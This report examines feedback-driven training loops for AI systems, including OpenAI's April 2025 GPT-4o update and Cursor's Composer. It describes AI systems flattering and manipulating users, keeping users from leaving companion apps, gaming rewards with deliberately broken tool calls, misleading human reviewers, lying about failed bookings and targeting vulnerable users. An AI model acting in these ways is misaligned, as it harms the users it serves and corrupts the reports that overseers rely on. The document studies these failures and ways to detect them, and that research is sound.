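A chatbot can raise engagement without helping the user by making it hard to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, and sorted 1,200 replies by tactic. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye. Such replies would increase the number of messages sent and make the user more likely to continue within ten minutes,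 one of the two signals Meta used to select training examples. The study is not evidence that Meta's characters behave this way.

Studies of companion users find a link between heavy use and lower well-being, but can't show which causes which. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged at the start tended to stay more engaged, and those with higher engagement at follow-up reported slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. The effects were small. Being one standard deviation more engaged at the start was associated, through engagement at follow-up, with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

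Less time with other people in person accounted for much of the link. But Zhang and colleagues measured that time in the same survey as later engagement and well-being, so their data can't show whether chatbots displaced human company or people with less company turned to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found a stronger link between companionship use and lower well-being among intensive users, but also leaves both explanations open.

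*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which can separate cause from effect. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on which Meta built its characters. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal (relationship-seeking) or cooler and more formal (relationship-avoiding). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

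In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking settings 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking settings felt sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment. This difference averaged 6 points and grew over the month. The relationship-seeking settings had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking setting instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

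They conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. Meta's annotators judge single replies, and its A/B tests last a week. If the lead in the trial shrank at a constant rate, it would still have been about 9.5 points at the end of the first week. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's participants followed a set schedule, while Meta's users talk when they like and many may have been talking to the characters for months. A four-week A/B test would take about as long as one generation of the chatbot, but the team could keep a small group of users on an old version while releases continue, and ask both this group and users of the newer versions how they are doing.

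## User reactions as reward in GPT-4o and Cursor

Meta used its users' reactions only to help select training examples. In April 2025 OpenAI went further and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward itself when training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

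OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, is short and mostly an apology. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May 2025, describes how the company trained and tested the update.

### How OpenAI trained and reviewed updates

OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers trained a pretrained model to imitate good replies written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning. The reward combined signals such as whether users liked a reply and whether it was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for its models. Engineers tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate.

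The candidate then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | No result published |
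| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

No test in this process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the review.

### What the thumbs ratings added

The April candidate combined changes to how feedback was used, how the chatbot remembered past conversations and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them.

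An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. A user asks about a business plan. An honest reply that points out a flaw gets 0.8 from the existing reward signals and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the existing signals have weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

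With w = 0.2, the honest reply's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. The honest reply still scores higher, so testing this change alone might not reveal a problem. But if another change, also tested alone, reduces the lead by 0.1, the two together put the honest reply 0.02 behind, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights or explained how it converted thumbs ratings into a reward.

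The software developer Simon Willison's favourite example of the effect was a Reddit post in which the new version of GPT-4o had praised an absurd business idea.

### The decision to release

OpenAI chose good test results over the impressions of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had also been trained to earn. Good ratings could mean that the replies were better, or only that the model had learned to get good ratings. An independent check would have needed a measure that wasn't in the reward, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later.

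OpenAI also says that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway, because users in the A/B test came back more often. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

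If nobody had recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI needed a test for it. If the team had identified it and been overruled, the results of another test might have been overruled too, so the company needed a rule that lets testers stop a release.

### Withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the chatbot was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly without retraining. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

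### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it put into the GPT-4o update, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, but it is much less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its early assessment is that the changes together caused the problem. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

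The first account had stated more definitely that the model became overly supportive because OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same. The rollback didn't isolate the signal's effect either, because it removed all the changes at once.

The trouble may also have started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes emails OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The April update can't have caused those conversations, and restoring the previous version may not have ended them. The thumbs signal plausibly contributed to what happened in April, but how much is unknown.

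### Changes to the review process

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

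These changes give people who read the replies more power over a release, but don't remove user feedback from the reward. OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that.

Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because people can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it is good for them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how hard some users found it to give up the model in February 2026, when they were about to lose access to it. Those users would probably have rated GPT-4o very highly in a satisfaction survey.

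### Cursor's five-hour cycle

A programmer's reaction to a piece of code should be more informative than a thumbs-up for a conversation, because the code has to work. Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, uses such reactions to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training loop that can release a new version of the model every five hours. Everything known about the loop's results comes from Cursor.

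In each cycle, users work with the current version of the model, called a checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If no important score has dropped much, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the next cycle starts.

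The speed is mainly meant to keep the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say user reactions are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. Reactions to an older checkpoint would make learning even harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation. They also prefer real users to simulated ones, because a computer's response to a command is much easier to simulate than a person's response to the result.

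The company had already used a similar method on Tab, its model for suggesting edits, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor says the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss fewer bad ones.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports three results from an A/B test.

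| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The post doesn't report sample sizes, margins of error, starting values or the number of cycles over which the gains built up. The effects on users' behaviour look small. If one reply in ten had previously led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would mean about three fewer such messages per 1,000 replies. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but the post doesn't show that they do. Cursor has since released newer versions of Composer, so the figures describe an older model.

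Jackson and colleagues do not list every signal in the reward. They say part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. The first two measures in the table are presumably close to what the reward contains. If so, this A/B test has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

### Two reward exploits in Composer

Composer uses commands called tool calls to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left every example with an invalid tool call out of the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted against it.

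Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task that Composer solves a fifth of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An example with a broken call was discarded and earned 0, more than an honest attempt. Training presumably made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, which left broken calls relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt is better on average.

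The other exploit was harder to remove. Composer was penalised for bad edits but not for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, so Cursor could not count every question as a failure. But asking more questions never stopped being advantageous under this reward, and the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Engineers noticed the decline during monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Cursor's post doesn't describe the changes.

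In both cases, as in the other loops, people revised the reward after seeing what the policy did, but the review was less direct. Users reacted to individual replies without being asked to judge them, and the engineers who changed the reward looked at aggregate figures. The cycle doesn't require anyone to read a sample of replies before a checkpoint goes live.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because they are trying to get work done and will object if it goes badly, which turns every exploit into a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, such as broken calls and missing edits, which are also easy to count. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, and a subtle bug may take weeks to surface. Code with such a bug would stay in the user's files and could earn a good reward.

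Frequent updates also make it more harmful to discover a fault late. OpenAI needed three days to start withdrawing its GPT-4o update. In that time, a training loop with a five-hour cycle can release 14 more checkpoints, each trained partly on user reactions to the faulty ones before it.

### How a policy can corrupt its own feedback

Fresh judgements corrected the Atari reward models because the judge could see when an agent was exploiting a mistake. If a policy's behaviour looks better to the judge than it is, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, the next round's data record it as good. (Judges can also change their standards without being misled, which is a different problem.)

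In an invented example, a chatbot answers half of all questions correctly. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so they approve 60 per cent overall, and a quarter of the approved answers are wrong. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so reviewers approve 60 per cent of them. Overall approval rises to 75 per cent, although the chatbot is no more accurate. Without the more persuasive wrong answers, it would have to answer 75 per cent of questions correctly to reach the same approval.

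Now 40 per cent of the approved answers are wrong. A reward model trained on these judgements will learn that a persuasive style predicts approval, and will reward the next policy for using that style more. Neither extra judgements nor held-out comparisons would reveal the problem, because they would contain the same mistakes.

### Training that made errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with real people whether this can happen by accident. They used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

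For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers had checked programs in a pilot study, using 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

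The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. Each task had 250 questions. Reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
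|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, worse than chance. They were no less careful than before the models were trained. On the programs, for example, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

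The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test.

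As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The experiment covers only the start of the process described above, because the researchers trained each model once against a fixed reward and did not use the reviewers' mistaken approvals to train another round.

### A dispute over the reading task

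*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reviews the code and reports problems that the original paper does not mention. The stories had been cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

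Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the full story.

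They did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the improved model's remaining errors were still unusually convincing. They also didn't rerun the training with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. Only about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, so this criticism applies less to the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, since real reviewers often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of many reviews, but it doesn't explain why the policy also had to work without the source. A reasonable reading is that training for approval produces misleading answers when a correct answer is hard to find or goes unrewarded. It is still unclear how often ordinary training meets that condition. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead,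 and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

### Repeated rounds on simulated users

Carroll had earlier studied user feedback directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to play the users. In each round, the newest policy talked to the simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the policy on those ratings before the next round. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

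The experiments covered four situations. In one, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told of the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other three, users asked for emotional support, for advice on risky behaviour such as trying a drug, or about politics. The models learned to encourage harmful plans, leave out their dangers and agree with extreme opinions. The starting model, which had 8 billion parameters and had been trained to be safe, rarely did any of this, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

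In the most worrying experiment, only 2 per cent of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly change, and a reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

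This kind of targeting requires information about the judge. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and so do annotators who write the prompts and then judge the replies, as in Anthropic's and Meta's weekly batches. ChatGPT's memory feature gives a policy even more information about the user.

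Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training set, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data before training reduced harmful behaviour in some situations. In the booking task, this filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then more often nudged users to give up on the trip, which the filter was less able to detect.

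Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they concede that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. In the advice task, for example, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The results show what repeated training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users would give it. The closest real case is the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI saw a general shift towards flattery and reported nothing about targeting.

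Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the conversations used in training, because general tests may never include the kind of user a policy has learned to exploit. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside evaluator would need its cooperation to inspect them.

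## Cost, delay and drift compared

Among the loops with published timings, the slowest takes over 300 times as long per round as the fastest. Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours, while OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average. In the table, "Unpublished" marks figures the developers have not released, and averages are totals divided by the number of rounds.

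| Loop | Who judges | What the judgements change | Judgements per round | Length of a round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games (2018) | Contractors | Reward model | About 170 (average) | About 6 hours | About 40 |
| REvolve, driving | Ten evaluators | Reward code | 200 | About 50 hours of training; wait for judges unpublished | 7 |
| DeepMind's tower building | Raters marking recordings | Reward model | Marks on 55,000, then 66,000 episodes | Unpublished | 2 |
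| π\*0.6, box assembly | People labelling success or failure | Value function; the reward stays fixed | 960 | Unpublished | 2 |
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | Trained labellers | Reward model | 5,000 to 31,000 | Irregular | 4 |
| Anthropic's online stage | Crowdworkers | Reward model | About 4,400 (average) | About a week | About 5 |
| Llama 2 | Annotators | Reward models | About 100,000 (average) | A week | 14 batches, 5 policies |
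| Simulated rounds | A large reward model | A smaller reward model | 1,000 | 6,000 training steps | 4 |
| Meta's social chatbot | Trained annotators | Reward models | Unpublished | 19 to 41 days (public versions) | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Users and staff | Reward, through thumbs ratings | Unpublished | About ten weeks (average) | 5 updates |
| Cursor's Composer | Users | Policy; engineers revise the reward | Unpublished | 5 hours | Unpublished |

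The next table shows what changed between rounds and how people found out. It omits REvolve and the tower experiment, which gave no separate measure of drift.

| Loop | What drifted | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Policy's behaviour, when the reward model was frozen | The game's true score, hidden from the agent |
| π\*0.6, box assembly | Policy's behaviour: throughput fell after round one | Counts of finished boxes per hour |
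| OpenAI's summaries | Judges' standards, which stayed roughly constant | Repeated comparisons of human and model summaries |
| Anthropic's online stage | Policy's behaviour: replies became harder to rank | Lower accuracy on newer held-out comparisons |
| Llama 2 | Policy's behaviour: V3 rhymed worse | Staff read its poems |
| Simulated rounds | Policy's behaviour: overoptimisation | The gold model's scores |
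| Meta's social chatbot | Policy's behaviour: V12 overfitted to user traffic | A seven-day A/B test |
| GPT-4o | Policy's behaviour: flattery | Reactions after release |
| Cursor's Composer | Policy's behaviour: more questions, fewer edits | Monitoring of the share of replies with edits |

In most of these cases, people caught the fault with a measure that training did not maximise, such as a hidden score or a count of edits. Only OpenAI's summarisation team checked whether its judges' standards had drifted, and none of the projects tested whether the target itself had drifted.

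### How long a loop takes

A simple model gives the time a loop needs from start to finish:

elapsed time = rounds × (training + sampling + judging + checking).

Sampling is the time needed to record rollouts. Judging is the time from the request for judgements to the last answer, including any wait for the judges. Checking is the time needed to test the revised reward and the new policy.

Hazra and colleagues spread REvolve's 1,400 comparisons over seven generations, but they could have collected them all in the first. Suppose that each round takes 1 hour for recording the clips and 4 hours for checking, and that ten people judge at the same time, at 70 seconds a pair. The model gives these totals for the driving task.

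| | Seven rounds of 200 | One round of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 350 hours | 50 hours |
| Sampling | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Judging | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Checking | 28 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 388 hours | 58 hours |
| Comparisons per policy | 25 | 175 |
| Times GPT-4 rewrites the rewards | 6 | 0 |

Judging takes the same time either way, because the number of comparisons is the same. The extra 330 hours come from repeating everything else.

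The single round's only advantage is that it ranks its 16 policies more precisely. For two equally good policies, the standard error of a win rate is 10 percentage points after 25 comparisons and less than 4 after 175. But the team learns only which first draft is best. If GPT-4 then rewrites the rewards and the team trains once more, the total rises to about 108 hours before anyone has looked at the new policies.

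The single round also trains fewer policies, so a fairer comparison gives it all 112. On the same 16 GPUs, training them takes 350 hours and the whole round takes 358, only 8 per cent less than the seven-round search. With 112 GPUs the round would take 58 hours. Extra GPUs can't shorten the seven-round search in the same way, because GPT-4 writes each generation using the results of the previous one. A team with more hardware could instead run fewer, larger generations. On 24 GPUs, five generations of 24 policies would take about 278 hours, and the R²E experiments suggest the result might be just as good.

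Training takes much longer than judging here. With ten judges, one generation would need about 25,700 comparisons before judging took as long as training. But this assumes that the judges start immediately. If it takes three days for all ten to find half an hour, each round lasts 127 hours, including 72 hours of waiting for people. Seven rounds then take 889 hours, or 37 days, for the same amount of human work. A team in this position would gain more from scheduling its judges in advance than from buying faster computers.

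In other projects, other stages take the most time. In a round of box assembly, three robots need up to 53 hours for their attempts. The average 200 GPU-hours of training would take 25 hours on eight GPUs, so collecting the attempts probably determines how long a round takes. For Meta's social chatbot, the seven-day A/B test took 17 to 37 per cent of the time between releases. Language-model projects that buy comparisons in weekly batches can shorten the labelling by hiring more annotators, but they have to arrange this weeks ahead.

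### What theory says about the number of rounds

Every round repeats the fixed costs, so a team would like to know in advance how many rounds it needs. Theory provides partial answers under strong assumptions.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit. In this kind of task, the policy sees a prompt, gives one reply and earns a reward, and the reply has no effect on later prompts. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy in this setting is

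π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy does not always give the reply with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives two replies equally often, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the best policy gives the better reply 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent.

The paper develops separate algorithms for a fixed set of comparisons, for new comparisons in each round, and for a mixture of the two. Caution is useful with fixed data, so the algorithm assumes that replies with little supporting evidence are worse than they look. When people will judge the next round, the policy can try uncertain replies and learn from the judgments. In the paper's tests, practical versions of these algorithms did better than DPO and than RSO, a method based on rejection sampling.

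The KL penalty matters more in this theory than in many real loops. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their simulated rounds. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.001 multiplies a reply's initial odds against its rival by about 22,000. The best policy is then hardly random, and a tiny error in the reward model can change which reply it gives.

The number of useful rounds can depend on how many features the reward has. Theorists often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and spills, and that only the weights are unknown. If judges are also consistent and each round has enough comparisons to cancel out chance, comparing two policies reveals one combination of the weights. A new round then teaches the team something only if earlier comparisons don't already determine how the new policy compares with the old ones, and this can happen at most d times.

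The delivery robot's reward might have three features: speed, visible spills and hidden spills. At most three rounds could add information, and one round might be enough if it compared sufficiently varied policies. But the engineers didn't know about hidden spills until policy C produced them. Each time a review reveals a missing feature, the limit rises by one. A neural reward model has no short list of features, so the argument gives no useful limit for a chatbot.

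Researchers in deployment-efficient reinforcement learning count rounds directly. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of measuring how many different policies an algorithm uses to collect data, because replacing a policy is costly or risky in fields such as health care and robotics. The paper's method learns a simulator from the data collected so far and trains the next policy inside it. It learned simulated robot tasks with 5 to 10 deployments, while standard algorithms change the data-collecting policy hundreds to millions of times. The tasks had a known reward, so these deployments involved no human judgement.

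*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that some tasks need many deployments however much data each one collects. If a task lasts H steps, d measures its complexity and each deployment collects N attempts, the number of deployments K must satisfy

K > (H − 2) / (2 × ⌈log_d(N × H)⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer deployments, there is always some task on which the algorithm has at least an 18 per cent chance of ending with a policy that isn't close to the best.

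With H = 100 and d = 10, the formula gives a minimum of 9 deployments at 10,000 attempts per deployment and 7 at a million. Collecting a hundred times as much data per deployment lowers the minimum by only two.

Suppose a maze has 100 levels with ten doors each, and at every level one door leads on and the other nine end the attempt. A policy that chooses at random gets through six levels about once in a million attempts. If each deployment allows about a million attempts, the engineers will know the right doors for roughly six levels after the first deployment, and the next policy can start exploring from there. They will need about 17 deployments to finish the maze. Adding attempts to each deployment helps little, because each further level requires ten times as many.

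The theorem concerns the hardest tasks of a certain type, and most of the loops in this comparison start with an advantage. If engineers treat a chatbot's reply as a single action, H is 1 and the formula sets no minimum. A robot that first learns from demonstrations already knows most of the doors, which may be why two rounds were enough for large gains in box assembly. The number of rounds probably depends more on what the first policy can do than on the number of judgements. All of these results also assume a fixed target, so they don't cover rounds that a team needs because its judges changed their minds.

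### Training while people judge

Engineers can avoid idle time by overlapping the stages. In asynchronous training, they train the next policy while people are still judging the last one. Christiano and colleagues took this furthest, with acting, judging and reward modelling all running at once.

If training and sampling overlap with judging and checking, a round takes as long as the slower of the two pairs. In the driving example with a three-day wait for judges, training and sampling take 51 hours, while judging and checking take 76. Seven rounds then take about 583 hours, including the first 51 before there is anything to judge, compared with 889 without the overlap. If the judges respond at once, the overlap saves only about 27 of the 388 hours, because the computers are rarely idle even without it.

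The drawback is that each policy trains on stale data. When policy 4 starts training, people are still judging policy 3, so policy 4's reward reflects only their judgments of policies 1 and 2. If policy 3 has found an exploit, policy 4 may train on the same faulty reward. The correction arrives one round late, a delay of five hours at Cursor's pace and 19 to 41 days at Meta's.

Stale comparisons also contain less information about the current policy. The reweighting method that Ackermann and colleagues proposed makes this loss measurable, because statisticians have a standard estimate of how many equally weighted observations a weighted set is worth:

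effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Suppose a team has 200 old comparisons. The current policy is now more likely to produce the replies in 20 of them, so each of those gets a weight of 6, while each of the other 180 gets 0.5. The effective number of comparisons is 210² / 765, or about 58. The judges would have to supply about 3.5 times as many stale comparisons as fresh ones for the same precision.

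The loss may be small if the policy changes slowly. At Meta it could be large, since a reward model from September 2024 did little better than chance on live chats collected a month later. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the team rebuilt its set of selected replies from the latest user traffic with every model update, to keep the examples close to what the current model would encounter.

Overlapping the stages makes most sense when judges are slow and the policy changes little between rounds. It is a poor choice early in training, when the policy changes fastest and fresh judgements are most useful.

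### Judges respond to the current policy

Overlapping review with training assumes that a judgement means the same thing when it is applied as when it was made. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) casts doubt on this. People gave positive or negative feedback to a simulated learner, and they tended to give the same behaviour better feedback if the learner had previously done worse, and worse feedback if it had done better. They were apparently judging each action against what they had come to expect.

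This can distort a reward model fitted to such marks. Suppose one reviewer has watched the delivery robot spill four drinks per shift and gives a shift with one spill +1. Another is used to shifts without spills and gives the same shift −1. The average is zero, so the model treats a spill as neutral, although both reviewers dislike spills.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed treating human feedback as an advantage, the same quantity that the π\*0.6 robots learn from. An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, so the same action can correctly receive +1 under one policy and −1 under another. Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy directly from this feedback, without fitting a reward first.

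A team that wants to keep its reward model could record which policy each reviewer was watching. It could then treat the first mark as a preference for one spill over four, and the second as a preference for none over one. These preferences are consistent. Without this record, marks become hard to interpret as soon as the policy changes.

Pairwise comparisons avoid much of the problem, but people can still change what they look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues described this criteria drift and found that people need criteria to grade outputs but often discover those criteria only by grading. If so, a judge who starts to penalise jerky steering in round four may have learned to notice it, which would make the earlier judgements less informed. Holding judges to their first criteria would then preserve the mistake of overlooking jerky steering.

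### Measuring and limiting changes in standards

The most direct check is to repeat some items, called anchors, in every round. The delivery robot's reviewers could do this with the old recordings of policies A and B.

A team needs many judgements to distinguish a change in standards from chance. If the preference for B rises from 90 to 97 per cent, the team needs about 190 independent judgements of the anchor in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly all of the 200 comparisons in a REvolve generation, but only 4 per cent of a weekly batch at Anthropic. Teams that collect few comparisons per round can therefore detect only large changes in standards, unless the same people judge the same anchors each time, which removes some of the variation.

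Using several kinds of anchors can also show what has changed. If reviewers are tired, their preferences on all anchors should move towards 50 per cent. If they have become stricter about spills, only the anchors that involve spills should move.

The two problems need different corrections. For tired reviewers, engineers can add a reliability factor a for each round to the Bradley–Terry formula:

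P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(a × (r_B − r_A))).

In the earlier example, a fifth of the answers became random and the preference for B fell from 90 to 82 per cent. Setting the factor a to 0.69 for that round accounts for the fall, so the difference in reward stays at 2.2 and the penalty per spill at 1.05. When reviewers become stricter, no single factor can correct for the change, because their preferences change on only some pairs. The team then has to decide which standard it wants and either relabel or drop the old comparisons.

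Reviewers may remember anchors or recognise them. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers could recognise test questions that used outputs from an old model. Mixing a rotating pool of older rollouts in with new ones makes this less likely.

A team that has kept its early versions can also check for drift by comparing them with later ones. Suppose a chatbot goes through eight versions, and each new version beats the one before it 55 per cent of the time. If the judges have applied a single standard, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that version 8 will beat version 1 about 80 per cent of the time. If it wins only 65 per cent of the time, the judges' standards may have changed along the way, or people may have liked each version partly because it was new. A few dozen comparisons between versions 1 and 8 would be enough to notice a gap this large, provided that the seven earlier results were precise.

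Hazra and colleagues also point out that Elo scores can rank policies from different methods only if people have compared those policies with each other. Teams should therefore store old policies, or at least many of their rollouts, until the project ends.

Stable guidelines reduce the changes that a team causes itself. Meta could not keep all its questions to annotators the same, because the chatbot gained features such as image creation and developed new faults. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta did always ask whether a reply was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern. The team can compare these answers across versions even when the rest of the form has changed.

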